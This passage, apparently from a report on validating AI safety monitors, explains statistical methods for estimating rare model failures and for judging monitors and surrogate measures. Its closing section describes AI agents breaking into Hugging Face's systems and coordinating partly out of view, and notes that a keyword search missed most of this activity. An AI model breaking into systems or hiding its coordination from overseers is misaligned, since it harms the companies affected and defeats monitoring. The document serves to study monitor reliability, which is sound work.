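Importance sampling draws responses from a second model that fails more often, then corrects for the difference. Statisticians call the second model the proposal, and the model under test is the target. Both models assign a probability to any given response, so the team can give each sampled response a weight:

weight = probability under the target / probability under the proposal

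The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failing responses divided by the number of responses sampled.

Suppose the target gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt once in 10,000 times, and the proposal does so half the time. If the proposal makes every harmful answer 5,000 times as likely, each one has a weight of 1/5,000. About 250 of 500 responses from the proposal will be harmful, so the estimate is

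250 × (1/5,000) / 500 = 0.0001.

The standard error is about 4.5% of the failure rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million responses for the same precision. With only 500 responses, it would find no harmful answers 95% of the time.

### When a few large weights decide the result

That example assumes the proposal makes all harmful answers more likely by the same factor. Suppose instead that the target's harmful answers are of two types, and the proposal rarely produces one of them:

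| | Direct answers | Answers that begin with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Rate under the target | 0.6 in 10,000 | 0.4 in 10,000 |
| Rate under the proposal | 50% | 0.02% |
| Weight | 0.00012 | 0.2 |

About 90% of samples of 500 will contain no answers of the second type. Each of these samples will give an estimate of about 0.6 in 10,000, with a 95% interval of 0.55 to 0.65, which excludes the true rate of 1 in 10,000. If a sample contains one such answer, the estimate is 4.6 in 10,000, with an interval from below zero to about 12. The estimates average to the true rate over many studies, but a team usually runs only one.

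A common check is the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the sampled failures' weights divided by the sum of their squared weights. In this example it is 250 when the sample has no answers of the second type and 1.3 when it has one. The check therefore gives no warning in the 90% of studies that miss the second type. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, likewise warn that similar weights among the observed failures don't show that the proposal covers the unobserved ones.

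They also separate the two sources of error. With N responses, the variance of the estimate divided by the square of the true rate is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where r is the share of the proposal's responses that fail, and D measures how far its mix of failures differs from the target's. In both examples r is about 0.5. D is zero in the first and about 400 in the second, which raises the standard error from 4.5% of the failure rate to 126%. A good proposal has to make failures common while keeping their natural mix.

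### Tests near 1 in 10,000

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested importance sampling on five open models with up to about 14 billion parameters. They used 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When each model answered once, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests and Olmo 3 7B to 0.3%. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of requests and Olmo to 18%.

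Some of that increase could come from false alarms by the grading model. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe responses on average, there would be a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in a set of 10,000. Olmo's 18% suggests that the false-alarm rate was usually much lower, though it may differ between models. Importance sampling doesn't remove these errors, because it estimates how often the grader would flag the target's responses as harmful.

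The researchers compared importance sampling with ordinary estimates from 10,000 responses. They report that it matched those estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts in two models, and its advantage was larger for rarer behaviours.

The check is much stronger at 1 in 1,000 than at 1 in 10,000. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 responses give an exact 95% interval of 4.8 to 18 per 10,000, while a single harmful answer gives 0.03 to 5.6 per 10,000. The comparison also left out requests with no harmful answers among the 10,000. A request with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 had a 37% chance of being excluded, and if it was included, its estimate from ordinary sampling could not be below the true rate. Some of the paper's estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which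 is too low to confirm by ordinary sampling.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. This often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. On Qwen2.5 7B, one request had a 1 in 5,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, while its riskiest rewording had a 45% chance. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers after fewer samples. A very precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor predictor of the risk when the next user words the same request differently.

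### Tests down to 1 in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested estimates of much smaller probabilities on 319 events whose true probabilities they could calculate in another way. Most of these events were the appearance of a particular token in a short continuation generated by GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) or Gemma 2 (about 2.6 billion).

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Adding up one particular token's probabilities until it first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the probability that a response contains it, even if that response never does. Averaging these estimates over many responses gave reference probabilities with standard errors of about 1% for the rarest events. Counting appearances instead would take about 100 billion responses to estimate a probability of 1 in a billion to within 10%.

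The researchers trained a separate proposal for each event and measured how many samples it took for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth. In 50-token continuations by GPT-2, events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million typically required about 1,100 samples instead of 92 million. The method used about 950 times less computation, including the computation for training the proposal. The advantage shrank when the researchers required more accurate estimates.

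For more common events, training the proposal can cost more than it saves. These results are for GPT-2 producing three chosen tokens in order:

| True probability | Ordinary samples | Proposal samples | Reduction in total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017-fold |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42-fold |
| 3 in 100,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4-fold |
| 5.8 in a million | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6-fold |
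| 1.3 in a million | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35-fold |

The method used more computation than ordinary sampling in the first two rows. The second column is close to three divided by the probability, as in the rule of three, because ordinary sampling mainly has to find one example. Estimating a failure rate to within a factor of ten is a modest goal, but a team could use the estimate to judge whether to expect 10 failures a day or 1,000.

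The results show that importance sampling can work at these probabilities, but the events were unusually convenient because the researchers could train each proposal directly on the probability of the chosen token. A failure such as an agent deleting important data has no such simple signal, and researchers have no independent way to calculate its true probability.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier ones

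A team can also estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common steps, each of which needs a moderate sample. If 1 prompt in 10 produces a long answer, 1 in 10 long answers is very long, and 1 in 10 very long answers is endless, the probability of an endless answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this approach in a method called RARETRAP. It needs only the model's answers, so it also works on models that are available only through a paid service. The researchers looked for extremely long answers and answers that repeat themselves. For one model, Qwen3-14B, they estimated the probability of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens as follows:

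1. They tried 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 440 tokens.
2. Starting from those 100 prompts, they made small random changes to get 900 more that also passed 440 tokens. The longest tenth of this new set of 1,000 had at least 645.
3. They repeated the process from the new top 100. This time, 331 of the 1,000 answers reached 20,000 tokens.

The estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.331 = 0.33%, from 2,800 answers. An ordinary sample of that size would contain about nine such answers, giving a standard error of 33% of the rate. If all the prompts in each step were independent, splitting would reduce the standard error to about 14% of the rate. The real error is larger because many prompts are slightly changed copies of one another.

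The method requires a score that rises as the failure gets closer. Answer length is one such score, but many serious failures are binary and don't provide one.

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models and two commercial ones, and their lowest estimated failure rates were a few in 10,000. In each of the four cases they checked against ordinary sampling, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. They write that "substantially deeper probability estimates are not validated in this study". The method can continue through more steps, but an error in any step carries over into the final product.

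The estimates also depend on the prompts, which RARETRAP builds from random numbers using a second language model. Changing that model altered some estimates by a factor of more than 50. The paper describes its estimates as controlled reference measures, which a team can use to compare models on the same artificial prompts but not to predict how often users will see a failure.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

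A team can also estimate the risk for each of a few hundred prompts and extrapolate to a much larger number. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with the probability that each prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the level that only 1 prompt in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, suggests that for large n the relationship should often be close to

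−ln(−ln Q(n)) = c × ln n + d.

The researchers fit c and d to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend the line. Under this formula, −ln Q falls by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose 1 prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 1 in 10,000, and 1 in 1,000 has a failure probability above 1 in 1,000. If Q is the failure probability, −ln Q falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a drop of 25%, as prompts become ten times rarer. Two more tenfold steps with the same percentage drop bring it to 3.89, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should fail about 2.1% of the time. If each of those two drops were 20% or 30% instead, the estimate would be 1.2% or 3.4%.

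Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the truth. For the worst prompt, over a wider range of sizes, 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude and 34% were too low. The average error for the worst prompt was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

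Most of these tests forecast the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and looked for a key word. In 75% of cases, it correctly forecast whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed 50%. The method gives no uncertainty estimates and assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. People who adapt their requests to the model's answers would break that assumption.

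Jones and colleagues suggested that importance sampling could measure the individual probabilities with fewer samples, and Angell and colleagues later used it to make similar forecasts. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst risks among the other 70%, and the predictions matched well. They split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request were probably in both groups. The match is therefore evidence about new wordings of familiar requests, and completely new requests could be harder to predict.

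### Scoring estimates of small probabilities

The usual error measures work badly for comparing these methods. If the true probability is 1 in a billion, an estimate of zero has a tiny squared error. Dividing the error by the true probability before squaring still favours an estimate of zero, which scores 1, over an estimate ten times too high, which scores 81. A method that never finds a failure can therefore beat one that gives a useful warning. Logarithmic error treats overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally, but it is infinite when the estimate is zero.

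Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that avoids these problems. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the penalty is

∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from q to p.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α determines which direction costs more. The score is proper, which means that someone who is uncertain about the true probability gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting an honest average. When ε is negligible and the penalties are rescaled so that common and rare events count equally, they are:

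| α | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 1.4 |

An estimate of zero receives a much larger penalty, about 993 when α = 2 and ε is a thousandth of the true probability.

The choice of α can change which method scores better. On very small models, Parulekar and Liu compared their splitting method with an older one that tends to overestimate. Theirs did better on two of three models when the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, and nearly tied on the third. When the score penalised underestimates much more, the older method could do better. A team therefore has to choose the penalty before comparing methods, just as it has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss. It also needs events with known probabilities to calculate the score, so it can't use the score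 to check an estimate for a failure too rare to measure.

### What a validation study gets

A failure rate alone is useful for planning. It tells the team how many failures an ordinary audit will contain and what share of the monitor's flags will be real. Kaur's limit on what clean results can show doesn't apply to these estimates, because they don't rely on clean results from ordinary prompts. But measuring sensitivity also requires actual failures, and the methods differ in whether they supply any:

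| Method | Failure rate | Failures to test the monitor on |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | For a fixed prompt | Yes, with weights |
| Splitting | For a chosen distribution of prompts | Yes, but many are related |
| Extreme-value forecast | For a larger number of similar prompts | None beyond those in the original test |

With importance sampling, the weights can correct for an unnatural mix of failures, which is the cause of the spectrum effect. The estimate is

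sensitivity = total weight of flagged failures / total weight of all sampled failures.

For a monitor that reads activations, the team should run the target model on each sampled response and use those activations, because the proposal's activations may differ even when the text is the same.

The correction works only for types of failure that appear in the sample. In the earlier example with two types of harmful answer, suppose the monitor catches every direct answer and misses every answer that begins with a refusal. Its true sensitivity would be 60%. But 90% of studies would contain about 250 direct answers and none of the other type, so the monitor would appear to catch everything. With zero misses, the exact lower bound on its sensitivity would be 98.8%.

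Splitting produces failures that are representative of the chosen prompts, but the 331 very long answers from Qwen3-14B came from at most 100 prompts, so the team should treat each family of prompts as a cluster. A monitor that works on artificial prompts also may not work on requests from users. In both cases, a few natural failures found without using the monitor would be a valuable check.

Validating a monitor that classifies whole checkpoints requires failing checkpoints, and a thousand harmful answers from one checkpoint still count as one case. For such a monitor, the main benefit is a better reference label. A team could distinguish a checkpoint that fails once in 10,000 times from one that fails once in 1,000, which a 72-answer audit can't do. To do this with 1,000 samples for each of Angell and colleagues' 313 requests, the team would have to grade 313,000 responses per checkpoint.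 It could reuse some responses for the next checkpoint by recalculating their weights, as long as the two models are similar enough to keep the weights fairly even.

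## Evidence from many interventions: when a surrogate predicts the outcome

A team may also want to use its monitor as a surrogate for the audit when deciding whether an intervention (a deliberate change to training, such as filtering the data) makes models safer. A monitor that detects bad checkpoints very well can still be a poor surrogate, because an intervention can change the relationship between the monitor's score and the model's behaviour.

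These invented figures are for the same three points in training under three methods:

| Training method | Failure rates predicted by the monitor | Audited failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2%, 10%, 20% | 2%, 10%, 20% |
| Penalty on changes in activations | 1%, 5%, 10% | 2%, 10%, 20% |
| Some harmful examples removed | 2%, 10%, 20% | 1%, 5%, 10% |

The correlation between monitor and audit is exactly 1 within each method and 0.70 across all nine checkpoints. But a team that relied on the monitor would adopt the penalty, which does not improve behaviour, and reject the data filter, which halves the failure rate. The penalty acts directly on the activations that the monitor uses, so it can lower the score without making the model safer.

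The trait-space study's main test contains no comparison of this kind, because all of its checkpoints came from one training method.

### Prentice's criterion

Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to judge a drug by a blood test or a scan instead of waiting to see who survives. Ross Prentice gave the first formal definition of a valid surrogate in 1989. Under his definition, a test for an effect of treatment on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, review the methods that followed and explain how Prentice turned the definition into conditions on data. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must capture all of the outcome's dependence on treatment:

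P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

This doesn't hold in the table above, where checkpoints with the same predicted failure rate have different audited rates depending on which method produced them. At a predicted rate of 10%, the audited rate is 10% with standard training, 20% with the penalty and 5% with the data filter.

The condition is hard to check in a single trial because the researcher has to use an equivalence test to show that treatment has no remaining effect after adjusting for the surrogate. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* lists lack of power as a main obstacle, along with an assumption about the two treatment effects that is hard to verify.

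With failure rates near 10%, detecting a 5-point difference between two methods with 80% power takes roughly 565 prompts per method. Showing that the difference remaining after adjusting for the monitor is less than 1 point either way takes roughly 15,400 per method, if the adjustment removes little of the noise. Neither figure allows for differences between runs.

Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that Prentice's condition also rules out any effect that bypasses the surrogate, including effects through unmeasured variables. Even data that satisfy the condition don't prove that improving the surrogate improves the outcome, because something else may cause both. For example, weak safety training might make a model's activations drift more and also make it fail more often. Reducing the drift would then not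 reduce the failures.

The worst case is the surrogate paradox, in which treatment improves the surrogate and better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes, yet treatment makes the outcome worse.

### The heart drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a similar case. Among survivors of a heart attack, extra beats from the heart's lower chambers are a risk factor for sudden death, and some drugs suppress these beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), nobody knew whether these drugs reduced the risk.

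The investigators first gave patients the drugs openly and kept those who responded. 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial* describes a response as an 80–90% suppression of the arrhythmia. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. The trial therefore tested the surrogate directly, because the drugs were known to suppress the arrhythmia in these patients.

NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the deaths for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months:

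| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate. The 95% interval for the difference in death rates is about 2.5 to 7.2 percentage points. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* records that they stopped testing a third drug, moricizine, in 1991, also because of excess deaths.

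*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) reports that earlier company records on more than 3,000 patients had shown no sign of this harm. These patients already had a high risk of dying, so without a randomised control group it would have been hard to tell which deaths the drugs had caused. Records from thousands of monitored checkpoints have the same weakness if the team has no matching runs without the intervention.

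CAST alone refuted the rule that suppressing these beats saves lives, but it could not show how well the surrogate would predict the effects of other drugs, because that takes many trials.

### Individual-level and trial-level association

Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and their colleagues developed methods for combining such trials in the late 1990s. They separated two kinds of association, each with its own R², the share of variation in one quantity that another explains:

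- Individual-level association measures whether patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes.
- Trial-level association measures whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate have larger effects on the outcome.

For a training monitor, the individuals are checkpoints or runs and the trials are interventions. The simplest way to estimate trial-level association has two stages. The team first estimates each intervention's effect on the monitor and on the audit by comparing it with a control. It then fits a line through the pairs of effects:

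effect on audit = a + b × effect on monitor + error.

Each intervention contributes one point to this line, however many prompts went into it.

Either kind of association can exist without the other. Schultzberg (2026) proves this with two constructions in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*. In the first, each intervention affects the outcome only through the surrogate, so Prentice's condition holds exactly. But a higher surrogate value improves the outcome under about half of the interventions and worsens it under the rest, so the size of the surrogate effect does not predict whether an intervention helps. In the second, the effect on the surrogate equals the effect on the outcome in every intervention, but Prentice's condition fails. Each individual's surrogate value is measured with noise, so knowing the treatment still helps predict the outcome.

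*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* reports that health agencies deciding which drugs to pay for give most weight to trial-level evidence. Weir and Taylor quote guidance from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence that patient-level association alone is not sufficient.

### The surrogate threshold effect

A trial-level R² doesn't tell a team what to do with a particular result. Tomasz Burzykowski and Buyse proposed a more practical measure in 2006, the surrogate threshold effect. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the outcome. With the fitted line, the threshold is the value of x at which the lower end of the prediction interval reaches zero:

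a + bx − t × s × √(1 + 1/k + (x − x̄)²/Sxx) = 0.

Here k is the number of past interventions, x̄ is their average effect on the monitor, and Sxx is the sum of squared deviations from that average. The symbol s is the scatter of points around the line, and t comes from the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom.

Take a monitor for which every 1-point reduction in the predicted failure rate goes with a 0.8-point reduction in the audited rate, with a scatter of 2 points. Past interventions reduced the predicted rate by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The trial-level R² is then 0.8, which is high. If the fitted line matches these values, the thresholds for a 95% interval are:

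| Past interventions | Smallest predicted reduction that implies a real one |
|---|---|
| 3 | No reduction is large enough |
| 5 | 9.4 points |
| 10 | 6.1 points |
| 20 | 5.4 points |
| Unlimited | 4.9 points |

With three interventions, the slope is so uncertain that its interval always includes zero, and auditing each one on a million prompts would not change this. The earlier formula for correlations gives the same result because its standard error is infinite with three observations.

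### Errors in each intervention's effect

The thresholds above assume that the team knows past effects exactly. In practice each effect is an estimate, and noise makes the association look weaker than it is. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, Schultzberg shows that

observed R² = reliability of surrogate effects × reliability of outcome effects × true R²,

where reliability is the variance of the true effects divided by the variance of the estimated ones. In his main example the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, so a true R² of 0.6 appears as 0.24.

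More prompts raise the reliability only up to a point. In the earlier example of dividing an audit budget, failure rates averaged 10% and varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the true effects of interventions also have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the monitor's effects are free of error, the figures are:

| Runs per method | Prompts per run | Reliability of audit effects | How a true R² of 0.6 appears |
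|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 25% | 0.15 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 33% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 72 | 77% | 0.46 |
| 10 | Unlimited | 83% | 0.50 |

A team can correct for the noise by subtracting the known error variances from the observed variances, but the corrected R² is still uncertain. Schultzberg ran simulations with 200 interventions, a true R² of 0.5, and as much noise as signal in both measures. The uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13, and the corrected estimate averaged 0.53 with a typical error of 0.17.

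The correction can overestimate R² if the errors are correlated. When the true R² was 0.6, Schultzberg's corrected estimate was 0.86 with an error correlation of 0.3 and 0.98 with a correlation of 0.5. Correlated errors are a particular risk for training monitors because teams usually apply the monitor and the audit to the same runs. A run that turns out badly by chance raises both results, so individual-level association looks like trial-level association. Estimating an intervention's effect on the monitor from one set of runs and its effect on the audit from another avoids the problem but requires more training.

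Comparing every intervention with the same few control runs causes a different error. If those runs were unusually bad, every intervention will look better than it is, and adding interventions won't correct this.

By the earlier formula, it takes 48 interventions to show that a trial-level correlation exceeds 0.8 when its true value is 0.9, even without measurement error. With ten runs for each intervention and ten for its control, that is 960 training runs.

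### When a team can skip the full test

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, applies trial-level surrogacy to products built on language models. Companies test changes to these products with offline evaluations, then often run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version. He considers the offline result enough on its own if, given the observed offline effect, the probability that the change fails to improve the online outcome is no higher than a chosen limit.

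If the true effects follow a joint normal distribution, a company can ship a change without an A/B test when its offline effect is at least

s* = μS + (z√v − μY) × A/Ω.

Here, μS and μY are the average offline and online effects, A is the variance of the observed offline effects, Ω is the covariance of the true effects, and v is the variance in online effects that the offline result does not explain. For a 10% limit, z is 1.28.

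In the paper's invented example of a customer-support agent, the true R² is 0.6 and the threshold is 2.94 percentage points. Under the rule, 14% of changes ship, 6% are dropped and 80% go to an A/B test. With a 5% limit, fewer than 10% of changes ship or are dropped without an A/B test. Even a fairly good surrogate would therefore replace only a small share of the full tests.

Schultzberg sets no minimum number of past interventions. His simulations used a 5% limit on the share of shipped changes that didn't help. The share exceeded this limit in 20% of the datasets with 100 past interventions, 13% of those with 200 and 6% of those with 400. Few teams will have even 100 comparable training interventions.

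The real data came from 183 headline tests by the website Upworthy. A language model scored how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. Both measures were fairly reliable, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. The threshold was 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline would have needed an A/B test. Clarity and clicks are different goals, so the result is an example of the method ruling out a poor surrogate, but it is not evidence about safety evaluations.

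The strongest assumption is that past and future interventions come from the same population. Combining data filters, penalties and changes of model to get more interventions can create an association that none of these types has on its own. Schultzberg constructs two groups of interventions with an R² of zero in each and 0.81 overall, because one group has larger average effects on both measures. The method also depends on the effects being normally distributed. When he drew a fifth of the interventions from a group with a weaker link between the two effects, 26% of shipped changes failed to help, despite a 10% limit.

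An intervention can also change how accurate the grader is. In one of his examples, a change improves quality by 2 points but makes the grader 3 points less likely to recognise a good answer. The measured effect is then −0.25 points, and collecting more answers makes this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

Once a company starts skipping A/B tests, it stops collecting the data that would reveal a failing surrogate. Schultzberg simulated a surrogate that stopped working for large offline gains, as might happen if developers learned to exploit the evaluation. The share of shipped changes that didn't help rose to 31%, and checks on the changes still going to A/B tests caught the failure in only 1.7% of simulations. When the company also tested a random 40% of the changes it shipped, it caught the failure in 96% of simulations.

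### The cost of checking a surrogate

Teams often use a surrogate to pick the best of many options, which makes its errors more harmful. If 100 training recipes are equally safe and the monitor's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the recipe that looks safest will seem about 5 points safer than it is. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that this overestimate of safety grows with the number of options, and that a surrogate can have an R² close to 1 and still lead a team to choose the worst option.

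Their criterion is about order. A surrogate's choices are always within a tolerance ε of the best available if, and only if, it never reverses the order of two candidates whose true values differ by more than ε. They recommend checking this by imitating the real decision. The team draws a group of candidates at random, lets the surrogate choose one, evaluates that choice properly, and repeats. The number of real evaluations depends on the claim, here at 95% confidence:

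| Claim about the chosen candidate | Real evaluations |
|---|---|
| It usually reaches a stated minimum value | 120 |
| Its value is seriously overestimated less than 1% of the time | About 300 |
| It is close to the best of 100 candidates at least 90% of the time | 5,990 |

The last two figures assume that the check finds no errors, and the 300 comes from the rule of three. Checking random candidates instead of chosen ones would take about 30,000 evaluations with no errors found to support the second claim for groups of 100, because selecting by the surrogate's score may pick exactly the rare candidates it scores too high.

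Ma and Zhao tested these ideas on 432 fitted surrogates for three tasks. Two tasks involved choosing settings for small machine-learning models, and the third involved choosing a neural network design. They already knew the true value of every candidate. A check that imitated the decision had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the quality of the surrogates' later choices, even when limited to 120 rounds. For R², the correlation was as low as 0.33. Two surrogates built the same way overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates, but with 1,000 candidates to choose from, one never chose an overrated candidate and the other always did.

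A successful check therefore applies to one fitted surrogate, and the team has to repeat the whole check if it retrains the surrogate or changes the kind of candidates. None of the tasks involved the behaviour of language models. Ma and Zhao's third check is also conservative enough that even a perfect surrogate can fail it. For training monitors, the larger obstacle is the resources that real evaluations require. If each candidate is a training recipe, a real evaluation means at least one training run and an audit, so even 120 evaluations would require at least 120 training runs and 120 audits.

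### When the audit's label is a proxy

All of these methods treat the audit as the outcome that matters, but an audit often measures an easily obtained proxy for real harm, such as a keyword or another model's verdict. The AUC is the probability that a random failure scores higher than a random safe case. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, proves that a perfect AUC of 1 on a proxy label does not guarantee any minimum AUC for the behaviour itself.

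The proof is short. Let scores be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the proxy label mark every case above 0.5 as a failure. The monitor then separates the proxy's two classes perfectly. Now suppose the true behaviour matches the proxy label in a random share a of cases and is the opposite in the rest. The AUC for true behaviour is

a² + ½a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)a = a.

If the labels match in 70% of cases, the AUC is 0.7. If they never match, the AUC is zero, and collecting more data with the same proxy label would not reveal the mismatch.

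We can restore a bound by also assuming that the distribution of scores among proxy failures is close to the distribution among true failures, and likewise for safe cases. Total variation measures this closeness as the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. If it is at most 0.05 for each pair, the AUCs on the proxy and the behaviour can differ by at most 0.10, so a monitor with an AUC of 1 on the proxy would have an AUC of at least 0.90 on the behaviour.

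Weon and Kang (2026) measured such a gap in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*. They used the first 50 characters of two models' responses to the same prompt to score how much the responses disagreed. The score had an AUC of 0.985 against a keyword label taken from the same 50 characters, but 0.592 against a judge's label of whether one full response refused and the other did not. The 0.592 figure depended on how the judge labelled unclear refusals. In a more controlled test on factual questions, the AUC was higher for the proxy than for correctness by 0.184 at 50 characters, and by at most 0.045 at 120 characters or more.

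Checking Xiao's assumption requires cases with both labels. A team could have people read a random sample of full responses, or check whether an agent's actions did any damage. It could then compare the monitor with those results as well as with the audit.

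## Records from real training and deployment

Real training runs and deployed models produce failures that nobody planned, and their logs often record what happened. But reviewers usually read only the cases that a monitor has flagged, so they don't see the failures it missed. This is verification bias, and reviewing more flagged cases doesn't reduce it.

Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts, and reviewers find 50 real failures among the flagged transcripts. The team now knows that 5% of the flags are correct, but it can't estimate sensitivity, because the only failures it knows of are those the monitor caught. Sensitivity calculated on those 50 cases is 100%, as it would be for any monitor with at least one correct flag.

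The team then reviews 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged transcripts, chosen at random, and finds no failures. If there are M failures among U unflagged transcripts, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is about

(1 − n/U)ᴹ.

This chance stays above 5% until M reaches about 295. The monitor may therefore have caught only 50 of 345 failures, a sensitivity of about 14%. Better guarantees take far more reading:

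| Unflagged transcripts reviewed, no failures found | Missed failures ruled out | Sensitivity is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 295 or more | 14% |
| 5,000 | 58 or more | 46% |
| 10,000 | 29 or more | 64% |
| 39,000 | 6 or more | 90% |

The last row requires reading 39% of everything the monitor passed, because failures are rare. If the flags had contained 500 real failures instead of 50, a sensitivity of 90% would allow 55 misses, and about 5,200 clean reviews would be enough.

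### The Begg–Greenes correction

If the reviewers do find missed failures, the team has to scale them up to the whole log. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard way of doing this for medical tests in 1983. Let F and U be the numbers of flagged and unflagged cases, and let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of failures among the reviewed cases in each group. Then

sensitivity = F × p₁ / (F × p₁ + U × p₀)

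specificity = U × (1 − p₀) / (U × (1 − p₀) + F × (1 − p₁)).

If reviewers find two failures among the 1,000 unflagged transcripts they check, the monitor's uncorrected sensitivity is 50/52, or 96%. But two in 1,000 implies about 198 failures among all 99,000 unflagged transcripts, so the corrected sensitivity is 50/248, or 20%. Specificity is about 99%.

The corrected figure is still very uncertain because it depends on two cases. The exact 95% interval for two in 1,000 corresponds to between 24 and 713 missed failures, or a sensitivity between 7% and 68%.

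The correction assumes that, within each group, reviewers are as likely to read a failure as a safe case. If they read unflagged transcripts mainly when a user complains, their sample will have a higher failure rate than unflagged transcripts overall, and the corrected sensitivity will be too low. If they prefer short transcripts and most failures happen in long ones, the corrected sensitivity will be too high. When the choice of transcripts depends only on something in the log, such as transcript length, the team can estimate the failures in each length group separately and add them up.

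### A search that missed most of an attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, examined the records with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) measures how much a selective search can miss.

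The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for terms linked to the break-in. They also had a copy of a message board on which the agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files. To check how complete the set of transcripts was, they randomly sampled 100 messages and tried to trace each to its author. Fifteen of the 100 concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to the transcripts.

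OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six of the fifteen. Both estimates are imprecise because the sample is so small, with exact 95% intervals of 4% to 48% for three and 16% to 68% for six. OpenAI then repeated the check on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them, with an interval of roughly 20% to 30%. Some failed traces were probably errors, so the true share may be a little higher. Even so, the keyword search had missed most of the activity it was meant to find.

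OpenAI then ran a simple search for the message board's address and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. This time METR matched 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the collection, and concluded that these agents wrote "well over 95%" of the board's messages. The exact confidence interval for 99 out of 100 begins just below 95%, so the sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim.

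The check worked because the message board was a second record that didn't depend on the keyword search. A team validating a monitor could do the same with security alerts or a log of file changes by sampling the failures recorded there and counting how many the monitor had flagged. This measures sensitivity only for failures that appear in the second record. For example, some of the agents' communication took place outside the main board, and a sample of the board's messages can't show how much.

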